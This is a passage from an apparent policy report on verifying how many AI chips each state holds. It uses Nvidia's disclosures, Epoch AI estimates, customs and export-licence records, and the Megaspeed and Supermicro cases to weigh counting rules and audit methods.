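The percentage applies only to Data Center revenue, and Nvidia doesn't publish how much of the Taiwanese total that was. If Data Center revenue was nearly all of the $42.3 billion, about $32 billion had American or European end customers and about $10 billion had end customers elsewhere. Nvidia didn't explain where those other customers were, but they could be in Taiwan itself, Japan, the Gulf states, Southeast Asia or China. After an allowance for networking, $10 billion would buy roughly 200,000 Blackwell GPUs at the average price for the January 2026 quarter.

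A customer "based in" a country may also keep its machines elsewhere. An American cloud company that installs Taiwanese-built servers in Malaysia is presumably an end customer based in the United States. The footnote is a better guide than the regional table to who uses or owns the chips, but it isn't reliable evidence of where they are. It also combines the United States and Europe in one number, which can't be used to check either one's declaration.

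The footnote is more interesting as evidence of what Nvidia knows about its end customers. To arrive at 76%, the company had to assign a large part of the Taiwanese builders' purchases to particular end customers or groups of them. It had made a similar estimate in its annual report for fiscal 2024, when it attributed about 19% of revenue, or about $11.6 billion, to a single indirect customer that bought mainly through system integrators and distributors. Kress's figure of over 99% for Singapore must also have come from some internal record of who the goods were for.

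Nvidia's newer breakdown of Data Center revenue, by type of customer, supports the same conclusion. In the quarter to July 2026, it assigned $48.7 billion to hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, and the other $40.3 billion to smaller AI clouds, industry and enterprises. Server builders don't clearly belong in either group, so Nvidia apparently classifies sales to them by the companies they supply. It also moved one company from the second group to the first after its business model changed, and recalculated the earlier figures to match.

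Nvidia therefore probably has a fairly good list of its large end customers. A supplier whose products are scarce has every reason to find out which orders are real and who is behind them. It is much less certain that Nvidia knows its small end customers. It calls the 76% an estimate, and a company can estimate a share well from its twenty largest accounts while knowing very little about thousands of small sales through resellers. These disclosures also don't show that Nvidia can match an end customer to particular chips or to a building. An inspector could reasonably ask for the calculation behind the 76%, but would probably get names and dollar amounts rather than serial numbers.

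Nvidia gave no such estimate with its regional table for the quarter ending in July 2026, even though revenue from Taiwanese companies was the highest in the series.

### Large customers without names

Nvidia's accounts also list the shares of its largest direct customers without naming them. Libnanews' news article *Nvidia* (2026) gives the figures for the latest quarter, which Nvidia reported in November 2026.

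| Period | Direct customers with at least 10% of revenue | Combined purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | 13% | $8 billion |
| Fiscal 2025 | 12%, 11%, 11% | $44 billion |
| Fiscal 2026 | 22%, 14% | $78 billion |
| Quarter to July 2026 | 16% | $15 billion |
| Quarter to October 2026 | 14%, 11%, 11% | $42 billion |

An inspector could have covered more than a third of Nvidia's fiscal 2026 revenue by checking the purchasing records of only two companies, and more than a third of its revenue in the latest quarter by checking those of three. These revenue shares don't show what kind of companies the customers are. In its 2025 annual report, Nvidia described its direct customers as server builders, system integrators and distributors, which generally sell to somebody else. The 2026 accounts add cloud companies and AI developers, so a large direct customer may now also be the end user.

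The percentages and the regional table together sometimes show which country a customer is based in. The largest direct customer of fiscal 2026 spent about $47 billion, more than all Taiwanese companies combined and more than twice as much as all Chinese companies combined, so its headquarters must be in the United States. It could be a server builder such as Dell or a cloud company that buys for itself.

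The same method helps to explain the jump in Taiwanese revenue in the summer of 2026. For the six months to July, Nvidia listed three direct customers with 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue, but only one customer reached 10% in the second of the two quarters. At least two of the three must have fallen below 10% in that quarter after accounting for 15% or more in the quarter to April. Each of those two spent at least $12.6 billion in the April quarter, more than all Taiwanese companies combined, so both are American. Their purchases dropped just as Taiwanese companies' purchases surged. This would fit American cloud companies starting to order through Taiwanese builders instead of buying directly, though Nvidia hasn't confirmed it and other explanations are possible.

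A company can also buy a large number of chips without reaching the 10% threshold. Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, so a direct customer could have spent $11.5 billion without appearing among the reported percentages. If a fifth of that went to networking, the rest would have bought more than 200,000 GPUs at the average price of January 2026. An end user that splits its orders among several server builders could buy even more without any builder reaching the threshold.

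## Where are the chips that American cloud companies buy?

Nvidia counts a sale as American revenue if the customer's head office is in the United States, wherever the customer keeps its machines. Hyperscalers are among the largest of these customers, and they run data centers on several continents.

Cloud companies call a group of data centers in one area a region. The *US ATLAS and US CMS HPC and Cloud Blueprint* (2023), written by American physicists working with the CERN laboratory, lists four Amazon regions in the United States and six in Europe. In Asia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google operate regions in Singapore, India and South Korea, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), and Amazon and Microsoft have opened or announced regions in Malaysia.

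A hyperscaler that orders 50,000 GPUs decides how many go to each region, and it can change its mind before delivery. The server builder's records contain the final address only if the builder delivers there rather than to the hyperscaler's warehouse. The hyperscaler can also move servers from Virginia to Johor, in Malaysia, two years later. The move may require an export licence, but it isn't a sale, so it doesn't appear in the vendor's sales records.

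### How Epoch AI assigns chips to owners

The best public figures on who has the world's accelerators are estimates of ownership. Epoch AI divides its estimate of each chipmaker's sales among the buyers. It assigns Google's TPUs to Google, Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, and Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia has so many customers.

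Epoch AI estimates how much of Nvidia's Data Center revenue comes from each large cloud company, starting from Nvidia's remarks that these companies together account for about half. For most of 2025, by Epoch AI's reading, that half came from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, but in the quarter to January 2026 "slightly over 50%" came from those four and Meta together. Epoch AI uses financial analysts' estimates to split the revenue between companies. For 2025, it estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's Data Center revenue, Meta 13%, Amazon and Google 9% each, and Oracle 7% to 8%.

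Epoch AI checks these shares against the companies' capital spending on buildings and equipment. Analysts had put Meta's share at about 11% in 2024. If the share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia products would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than the year before. That seemed unlikely during a rapid AI expansion, so Epoch AI raised the share to 13%.

The last step turns shares of revenue into shares of chips. Hyperscalers pay perhaps 5% to 10% less than other buyers, so each dollar buys them more. If *h* is their share of the market and *d* is their discount, their number of chips per dollar exceeds the market average by a factor of

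*(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)*

With half the market and a 10% discount, the factor is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. A 5% discount gives about 1.03.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total, and nearly 4 million of them were TPUs. Epoch AI separately calculated that the combined share of the five American hyperscalers had risen from 63% in early 2024 to 71%. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rented abroad.

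Epoch AI's figures are working estimates of who controls the chips, and they don't follow strict legal criteria. For example, Epoch AI assigns some jointly owned data centers to a single company. It also says that the project doesn't cover where the chips are located, and that American hyperscalers fairly often build data centers abroad.

Only some of Oracle's chips can be traced to a location. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips in the first three quarters of 2025, and that its site in Abilene, Texas, had about 250,000 installed by September. Abilene therefore accounts for about half of the purchases, and the rest could be in any of Oracle's other data centers or still waiting for installation.

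The 71% is the share of the world's accelerators owned by the five American hyperscalers, wherever the chips are located. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page summarises a separate estimate of location, based on customs records, that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States. The 71% leaves out other American owners, and adding just the cloud company CoreWeave and the AI developer xAI brings the American-owned share to about 78%. The difference of six percentage points between 78% and 72% would be 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. It could reflect American-owned chips in other countries, or it could be an error, because the two estimates use different methods and cover different periods.

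### Microsoft's chips in the Emirates

Cloud companies treat the capacity of their regions as confidential. The *US ATLAS and US CMS HPC and Cloud Blueprint* reports that even as prospective customers, physicists could expect only advice on which regions would suit them, without many details.

In November 2025, Microsoft gave an unusually specific account of its chips in the United Arab Emirates. It said it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s there, in a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. In September it had also received American licences to ship the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, in the form of Blackwell-generation GB300s.

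Neither figure is a number of chips. An A100's peak 8-bit rate is about 32% of an H100's, and a Blackwell GPU's is about 2.5 times an H100's. These ratios give the following conversion.

| | A100-equivalents | H100-equivalents | Actual GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the UAE by November 2025 | 21,500 | 6,800 | 6,800 to 21,500 |
| Licensed in September 2025 | 60,400 | 19,000 | about 7,600 |
| Total | 81,900 | 25,800 | 14,400 to 29,100 |

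The first row gives a range because Microsoft didn't say how many of the older chips were A100s. Microsoft also didn't publish its conversion method. If that method counted the GB300's very fast 4-bit arithmetic, the number of new GPUs would be lower than 7,600. Anyone who read the 60,400 as a number of chips would overestimate the count by a factor of about eight.

The Abu Dhabi government's media office reported a total of over 80,000 A100-equivalents, which agrees with Microsoft's figures, but it listed the licensed chips as A100s, H100s and H200s, omitting the GB300s. If the chips were a mix of those three models, 81,900 A100-equivalents would be at least 25,800 chips, and possibly many more. An inspector who relied on this statement would look for the wrong models and the wrong number of chips.

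The first row of the table covers chips that Microsoft said were already in the country, while the second covers chips under a licence, which only permits a shipment. Techzine's *Microsoft expands AI cloud with billions in Gulf region* reported that the GB300s would arrive over the following months and go into Microsoft's own data centers.

Microsoft's spending figures don't show how many chips it has in the UAE. The company reported capital spending of more than $4.6 billion on data centers there from 2023 to the end of 2025. Even if it had 21,500 chips there and had paid $30,000 for each, the chips would have cost about $650 million, or 14% of that spending.

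The disclosure is useful but covers very little of what Microsoft owns. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft owned at least 2.2 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips at the end of 2025. All the chips in the table, including those Microsoft had yet to ship, would be at most about 1% of that.

### Surveys of cloud regions

Because cloud companies publish so little, researchers at Oxford carried out a census of public cloud regions to see which countries had GPUs. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises the results as three groups of countries: a "Compute North" with enough infrastructure to develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mainly run finished models, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. Such a census can show that a region offers H100s, but not whether it has 500 or 50,000 of them. It also misses any accelerators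 that a cloud company keeps for its own use.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) draws on public reports to cover 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects made up 48% of the total investment. Among projects that reportedly involved AI, the American share was 27% by number and 56% by investment.

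This is good evidence that American companies have a large presence abroad, but investment is a poor measure of the number of chips, as Microsoft's spending in the UAE illustrates. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, and Richardson and colleagues couldn't identify an operator for 53% of the projects. They counted any company that ran a facility or provided cloud services from it as an operator, so an operator may not own the accelerators.

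### Territory, owner or user

A baseline declaration covers the accelerators a state "holds", so an agreement has to define "holds". It could mean the chips on the state's territory, the chips its companies own, or the chips its companies use.

The results can differ a great deal. In November 2025 the American government approved sales to the Emirati company G42 of chips equivalent to 35,000 GB300s, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). If that means 35,000 GPUs, they come to about 87,500 H100-equivalents. Once G42 and Microsoft had received everything in their licences, the UAE would declare about 113,000 H100-equivalents from the two companies under a territorial rule but only 87,500 under an ownership rule. (Microsoft has also invested $1.5 billion in G42, so an ownership rule would have to specify how large a foreign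 stake must be before it matters.)

For China, counting computing power by who uses it changes the total most. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of China's computing power in November 2026 was in rented data centers abroad. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected the share to be 24% by the end of the year, with three-quarters of it in Southeast Asia. If the rest is in China, counting by user makes China's total 25% to 32% higher than counting by territory.

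Counting chips by user comes closest to showing who can train a powerful model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Both companies rented nearly all of them. But use is also the hardest to count, and Epoch AI's range for OpenAI runs from 1.25 million to 2.2 million. Rentals can begin and end without any chip moving, and some pass through several companies. Microsoft, for example, rents computing power from smaller clouds and rents it out again.

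Sales records are most helpful under an ownership rule, because the company that pays for a chip usually owns it, at least at first. They are less helpful under a territorial rule. They are almost useless under a user rule, because the vendor isn't a party to the rental contract.

### Ten thousand GPUs in Johor

Suppose an American cloud company installs 10,000 H100s in Johor and rents them all to a Chinese AI developer for a year, with any licence that the American export rule of November 2026 requires. This arrangement is realistic. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds.

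| Rule that all three states follow | United States declares | Malaysia declares | China declares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Owner | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| User | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

Any of the rules gives the right total if every country follows the same one. If the agreement leaves the choice open, countries may count the same GPUs more than once. If the United States counts by owner and Malaysia by territory, the same 10,000 GPUs appear on two registers and the total is 20,000. If China also counts them by user, the total is 30,000.

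The GPUs can also go uncounted without anyone lying. The United States could leave them out because they are in Malaysia, Malaysia because an American company owns them, and China because its developer only rents them. States that want to declare as little as possible would choose this combination of counting rules. An inspector with Nvidia's ledger would then find 10,000 GPUs that were sold to an American company but appear in no country's register.

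Even if countries all count by the same rule, it may not settle who declares every chip. If the Chinese developer ends its contract and the GPUs sit idle, a count by use would miss them because they have no user. A count by ownership becomes unclear if the American company holds the servers through a Malaysian subsidiary. Malaysia would declare them if the agreement goes by legal title, and the United States would if it goes by the ultimate parent company.

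Territory is the best basis for the main count. Every chip is in one place at a time, inspectors can visit it there, and the host government can usually get them access. The register should also name the owner and any large renter, because otherwise the Chinese developer's access to 10,000 GPUs would appear nowhere in China's declaration. The American government could help check these entries by ordering the cloud company to produce records about Johor. As Richardson and colleagues explain, international law allows a state to claim jurisdiction over its own companies' conduct abroad.

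### The cloud company's own files

The asset register would be the most useful of those records if it includes serial numbers. It may identify buildings only by internal codes, so an inspector would also need the list that matches codes to street addresses. Delivery logs at the site would show when a server arrived, and transfer orders would show any later move.

An asset register can be out of date or false, but the company's monitoring software also records its machines' faults, temperatures and network connections. If a server is listed in Virginia but appears in the monitoring logs on the network in Johor, the discrepancy needs an explanation. Repair tickets provide another check, because a technician has to go to the rack to replace a failed GPU.

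The accounting department's ledger is less reliable for this purpose. It would show which subsidiary owns the servers and their value for tax, but the subsidiary's address may be an office far from the data center. Rental contracts and usage bills would identify the Chinese developer, though a bill may list only the region, not the particular GPUs. The company's own list of machines could also omit those it rents from another cloud, even if it offers them to customers as part of its Johor region.

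Inspectors checking Malaysia's declaration would need to search the cloud company's worldwide register, not just an extract for Malaysia. If a serial number from Nvidia's ledger is missing from the extract, the GPU could be in Virginia, or it could be in Johor and left out by the company. The worldwide register would give a location for the GPU that inspectors could visit to check.

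## What do shipping, customs and licence files add to a seller's own books?

When a server crosses a border, the carrier and two governments usually have records of it, as do the buyer and seller. Inspectors could compare the seller's ledger with these other records. When journalists investigated Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, they used trade records to find billions of dollars of imports that they could not have found in Nvidia's published accounts.

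### The papers for one shipment

Suppose a server builder in California sells 100 servers to a company in Malaysia. The sale produces the first four documents in the table, and also the fifth if American rules require a licence.

| Document | Who prepares it | What it records | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial invoice | The seller | Buyer, goods, quantity and price | No |
| Bill of lading (sea or land) or air waybill | The carrier, from the sender's details | Sender, recipient, description of the goods and route | No, but trade-data firms sell some shipment records |
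| Export filing | The exporter or its freight forwarder, before departure | Parties, goods, quantity, value and destination | No |
| Customs entry | The importer or its customs broker, on arrival | Importer, supplier, customs code, quantity and value | Usually not, but trade-data firms sell records from some countries |
| Export licence | The American government, after the exporter applies | Approved buyer, product and maximum quantity | Normally not |

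Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) explains that exporters send their filings to the American government electronically. The Census Bureau, the customs service and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, can all see them. The government doesn't publish the filings, so international inspectors would need its cooperation to see them.

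Five documents can all repeat the seller's own description of a shipment, so they aren't five independent sources. The exporter can copy the quantity and description from its invoice into the export filing, and the carrier generally accepts the sender's word for what is in a sealed crate. If the exporter describes the servers as "IT equipment" on the invoice, the same description may appear on all the other papers. The customs entry is the most useful addition to the seller's books, because a different company files it with a different government.

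Public trade statistics are much less useful than individual customs entries. According to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier. The figure covers everything under customs code 8471, from laptops to AI servers. That would buy about 6,200 eight-GPU servers at $300,000 each, containing 50,000 GPUs, or nearly 1.9 million laptops at $1,000 each. AI servers probably explain most of the increase, which began soon after Washington tightened its chip rules, but nobody can calculate the number of chips from the total for this code.

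Records of individual shipments are more useful if the sender named the product. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation, used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, enough for about 500 chips at $25,000 each. By comparison, Scher and colleagues' lowest estimate for chips smuggled into China is 100,000. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned and considers its total almost certainly too low.

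### Megaspeed's imports

Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. It rents out computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia, and the Chinese technology group Alibaba is one of its main customers. *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, published by The New York Times in October 2025, used records from the trade-data platform ImportGenius to trace nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Two months later, Bloomberg put Megaspeed's imports since 2023 at no less than $4.6 billion, or about 136,000 chips. According to the Thai newspaper Thairath, which summarised Bloomberg's report, the figures came from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data.

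Culper Research, a New York short seller, published its own analysis of trade records in May 2026. It disclosed in the report that it had bet on Nvidia's share price falling, so it stood to profit if readers believed its findings. According to Culper's summary, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Culper Research Is Short NVIDIA Corp*, the Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, imported $4.6 billion of products between December 2024 and January 2026, about $4.0 billion of it from one server builder, Aivres Systems of California.

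The two $4.6 billion totals support each other less strongly than they appear to. Bloomberg's figure covers imports into two countries up to November 2025, while Culper's covers one subsidiary over 14 months. Speedmatrix began operating only in August 2024, so the totals probably include many of the same shipments, and it would be wrong to add them together.

Bloomberg also reported that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the company's data centers, according to a Bloomberg summary quoted in Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* reports that American officials noticed a similar mismatch between the imports and the capacity of the data centers Megaspeed had disclosed.

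The explanation could be innocent, since some chips may have been in storage or at sites Nvidia didn't visit. An October 2025 letter from Senator Cotton's office mentions a Malaysian data center where American officials found chips still in their boxes. An inspector can still use the customs records to estimate how many chips Megaspeed has to account for.

The shipping records that are hardest for Nvidia to explain date from after June 2025, when it says it put Megaspeed on an internal block list. That same month, an American official and Singaporean police questioned Megaspeed's chair, Alice Huang, about possible diversion of chips to China. *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation republished by The Business Times, reports that more than $800 million of equipment containing Nvidia chips went to Megaspeed within the next eight months.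 Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm* adds that the equipment reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026, and that the shipping records listed most of it as containing Blackwell GPUs.

Those deliveries could have contained around 20,000 GPUs. The estimate is 24,000 at about $34,000 per chip, the average price from Bloomberg's totals, and about 16,000 if the equipment came as 72-GPU racks at $3.5 million each.

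Nvidia has not explained the deliveries, although the Times showed it some of the records in November 2026. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, said in a statement that the "voluntary block remains in place". Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that month and returned 11 days later, told House lawmakers that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Megaspeed, which has previously denied wrongdoing, said it was conducting an internal investigation and declined to comment further.

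### A buyer missing from Nvidia's ledger

Nvidia's claim that it blocked Megaspeed could be true even though the equipment kept arriving, because Megaspeed bought most of its servers from other companies. When Nvidia sells GPUs to Aivres, it records Aivres as the customer. Aivres builds the servers, sells them to Speedmatrix and has them delivered to Malaysia. Speedmatrix should then appear on Aivres's invoice, the waybill, the export filing and the Malaysian customs entry, but it needn't appear in Nvidia's sales ledger.

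Nvidia's regional figures don't show such a sale either, as Cingari points out in *Huang Is Out of the Game*. Aivres is headquartered in San Jose, so the chips in its $4.0 billion of servers would count toward the US figure, although the servers went to Malaysia.

To stop this trade, Nvidia would have to get its server builders to refuse Megaspeed's orders and check that they did. Nvidia may have blocked only its own direct sales, or builders may have filled the later orders with chips they had bought before June. Nvidia may also have known about the deliveries and let them continue. The Times concluded that Nvidia at times flouted its own block list, but nobody has shown publicly which explanation accounts for the $800 million.

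Senator Cotton's office said in its letter that Megaspeed had stopped ordering from Nvidia in the summer of 2025. Someone could have confirmed that from Nvidia's order book while servers were still arriving in Malaysia.

Nvidia may have records beyond its sales ledger. Senator Cotton's office put Megaspeed's purchases at nearly 2% of Nvidia's worldwide data-center sales in one year. Nvidia can estimate the end customers of Taiwanese server builders, so it probably keeps a file on a buyer that large. Huang's travel schedule for July 2025 also included a dinner with Megaspeed, though it isn't known whether he attended. An inspector should ask the chip designer for its files on end customers as well as its invoices.

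HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* says that Reuters reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 at Megaspeed, the buyer. The approvals total $13.3 billion, nearly three times the recorded imports, but they cover customer deposits, loans and data-center agreements as well as equipment.

One approval is for a $1.52 billion order of 440 Blackwell systems, and another is for a $2.12 billion deposit on 615 systems. Both come to about $3.45 million per system, which is what a 72-GPU rack costs, so the two approvals may represent about 32,000 and 44,000 GPUs. Each approval amends an existing agreement, so adding the two would count some racks twice if one amendment replaced or enlarged the other. An inspector would need the customs entries to find out how many racks arrived.

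### How firm the claims are

Trade records show imports, but most of the more serious claims about Megaspeed rest on other evidence. NDTV Profit's *Analyst's Old Post Warning Of Nvidia's 'China Problem' Resurfaces* (2026) reported in November that Megaspeed had faced no charges and described Culper's allegations as unproven.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Megaspeed's companies imported billions of dollars of Nvidia-based equipment | Trade records support this, and several news organisations have reported it |
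| The American government blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November 2026 | Fact; the government cited concerns about possible diversion, which is not a court finding |
| Alibaba secretly financed Megaspeed | Culper's inference from company filings; Alibaba, Megaspeed and Nvidia have not publicly confirmed it |
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | Allegation; Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia has said it found no diversion |
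| China drove over 20% of Nvidia's compute revenue in fiscal 2026 | Culper's opinion |

Megaspeed's imports account for only a small part of Culper's 20%. Nvidia's Data Center compute revenue was $162.4 billion in fiscal 2026, and a fifth of that is $32.5 billion. Speedmatrix's $4.6 billion of imports is about a seventh of that, even before subtracting the server builders' share and imports that predate the fiscal year. Culper also relies on interviews, including one with a former Nvidia director who put the Chinese share of the data-center business at 20% to 40%.

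Culper's figure combines chips that smugglers took into China with chips that Chinese companies rented in Southeast Asia. Under a territorial rule, China would have to declare only the first group. Even if Culper is right about the 20%, its estimate can't be used to check how many accelerators are in China.

### Nearly 900,000 approvals

American export licence applications are normally confidential, but in November 2026 the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used his legal authority to release those for AI chips bound for China. According to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the government approved 879,000. The approvals covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's similar MI325X.

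Yet Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, confirmed to analysts that the company had no revenue from H200 sales to China in its quarter to April 2026. The Daily Upside's *China Market Fallout Overshadows Nvidia’s Blockbuster Sales Growth* explains that the Chinese government had refused to approve the sales because it wanted to support domestic chipmakers such as Huawei. The chips therefore needed Chinese approval as well as an American licence.

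The released files distinguish approvals from deliveries. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) lists approved orders for Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the ride-hailing company DiDi, and reports that the files mark orders as "not shipped". If that label applies to every order on the list, it covers about 475,000 chips, more than half of the total approved.

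Some buyers also had approvals for chips from two suppliers. Tencent's approvals, for example, covered 150,000 chips, with 75,000 from Nvidia and about as many from AMD. It may have wanted all of them, or it may have wanted to choose between the suppliers later.

Treating approvals as deliveries could nearly double an estimate of China's stock. An H200 has the same peak 8-bit rate as an H100, so if all the approved chips were H200s, they would come to about 880,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 1 million at the end of 2025.

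Kress's figure of zero covers only Nvidia's H200s in that quarter. Nvidia responded to the committee's release that it had "since stopped shipping H200s to China", which implies that it had shipped some. dpa-AFX's *U.S. Approves 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $2.4 billion from licensed chip sales to China, but doesn't name the quarter. If all of that revenue came from H200s at $25,600 each, it would represent about 94,000 chips, or 11% of the number approved.

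Licence files have advantages over a designer's sales ledger. They name the intended end user even when a server builder or distributor handles the sale, and they set an upper limit on legal exports of the chips they cover. An inspector could start with the approved quantities, use export filings to count how many chips left the country, and then look for those chips on the importing state's register.

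### Tracing a random chip through its papers

Avellar and Grunewald propose checking exports by following a random sample of chips through all their documents, from the manufacturer to the exporter, the recipient and the final data center. An auditor would first confirm that the exporter had permission for the sale by comparing the licence with the invoice, the purchase order, the export filing and the buyer's statement of how it will use the chips. The auditor would then use the carrier's tracking data, the waybill or bill of lading, and the warehouse's receiving records to check that the goods moved as declared.

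BIS, an accredited outside auditor or the exporter's own compliance staff could do this work, and Avellar and Grunewald think language models could automate much of the reading. The method is cheap and not very intrusive, but they rate its effectiveness "Low", which is lower than any of the other five methods they consider for checking a chip's location.

They give several reasons. Smugglers can forge papers or hide behind companies whose real owners are hard to identify. There are many resellers around the world, and auditors may need a foreign government's help to get the records of a reseller there. American law generally doesn't hold Nvidia or a server builder responsible for what a reseller does, unless the company knew that the reseller meant to divert the chips.

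Avellar and Grunewald would therefore leave out indirect sales and use the method mainly to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling directly to prohibited customers. They expect it to work only against violators of low to moderate sophistication.

In Megaspeed's case, an auditor who checked only Nvidia's direct sales would trace the chips no further than Aivres. Aivres is also an American exporter, and checking its sales would lead the auditor to Speedmatrix and the deliveries in Malaysia.

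A larger sample can make up for some weaknesses but not for all of them. Let *f* be the share of chips that someone has diverted, *q* the chance that an auditor who traces a diverted chip notices a problem in its papers, and *n* the number of chips traced. The chance of catching at least one is

*1 − (1 − f × q)ⁿ*

Suppose smugglers had diverted 30,000 of the roughly 7 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that Nvidia had shipped by October 2025. If a diverted chip's papers always revealed the diversion, an auditor would have to trace about 700 chips for a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the papers revealed it only one time in ten, the auditor would have to trace about 7,000.

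Suppose instead that all 30,000 chips came from a single importer that had received 136,000. A sample of 13 of its chips would be enough if the papers always showed the diversion, and about 135 if they showed it one time in ten. Auditors would do much better by concentrating on suspicious importers than by sampling worldwide sales.

But if *q* is zero, no sample is large enough. This can happen without any forgery, because the papers may be accurate up to the last delivery they cover. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) describes a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs that turned up in a Shanghai data center. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built it, said it had shipped the rack legally to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, with all the required export permits and a signed promise not to resell it to restricted destinations. An auditor who checked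 those papers would have found nothing wrong. (Financing documents linked the rack to a Shanghai facility associated with Alice Huang, but Gigabyte has not named its customer, so this doesn't establish that Megaspeed bought it.)

The low rating is fair for Avellar and Grunewald's purpose of finding out whether chips have stayed where the exporter was allowed to send them. It's somewhat too harsh for checking a baseline declaration, because an inspector can use the documents to establish that the rack entered Malaysia and then ask Malaysia to show it or explain where it went. Gigabyte's papers would have been good enough for that.

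Malaysia might have had trouble answering. After the discovery in Shanghai, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, urged Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share its customer checks, so that the authorities could monitor how the buyers used the chips. The government should already have had the importers' customs entries, but entries under codes as broad as 8471 may not have given it a usable list of who had AI servers.

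## Can a server builder's accounts be relied on? The Supermicro case

Nvidia's sales records often end at a server builder. The builder's own records should show the next buyer and the delivery address, but an inspector would need to know how far to trust them. The best-documented example is Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a listed company in San Jose, California, that builds servers around Nvidia's GPUs. Its auditor resigned in 2024 because it could no longer rely on what the company's managers told it. In 2026, American prosecutors charged a Supermicro co-founder with conspiring to send servers to China.

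The auditor's doubts were about the accounts and the people behind them, while the charges are about where the servers went. A company can have problems with one and not the other, so the resignation was not necessarily an early warning of the charges.

### The auditor's resignation

In late July 2024 the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) told Supermicro that it had concerns about the company's internal control over financial reporting, according to Data Center Dynamics. Internal control means the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as having a second person approve any change to an invoice. A month later the short seller Hindenburg Research accused Supermicro of accounting manipulation and of evading sanctions, in a report that got more attention than EY's concerns. The next day Supermicro said it would file its annual report late.

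Supermicro's board set up a special committee to investigate with outside lawyers and forensic accountants. The committee gave EY its interim findings on 2 October, according to a company statement that TipRanks reproduces. EY resigned on 24 October. It had been Supermicro's auditor since March 2023 and had not yet issued an audit report, according to Moomoo's summary of the company's filing.

In its resignation letter, quoted in Intelligize's *Split with EY the Latest Bad News for Super Micro*, EY wrote that it could no longer rely on statements from management and the board's audit committee, and that it was "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management". It had also questioned whether the company was committed to integrity and whether the board could oversee the chief executive independently, according to an extract from the filing on TipRanks. Auditors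 seldom write so bluntly, but the published reasons didn't identify a false sale or a misdirected shipment.

Supermicro disagreed with the decision and appointed another firm, BDO, in November. The special committee finished its work in early December, after reviewing over nine million documents and interviewing 68 people, according to Tech Monitor. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee found "no evidence of misconduct" by management or the board but recommended new financial and legal leadership. The committee also said that the facts it examined didn't support EY's conclusions. The company said it didn't expect to restate past results, according to ABC News' *Super Micro's shares jump after server maker says review finds no evidence*.

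Neither EY's account nor the committee's is conclusive. The board that EY had questioned chose the committee, so the committee's findings are less independent than a regulator's would be. But the committee explained its conclusions in more detail than EY did, and EY never published the information that led it to resign.

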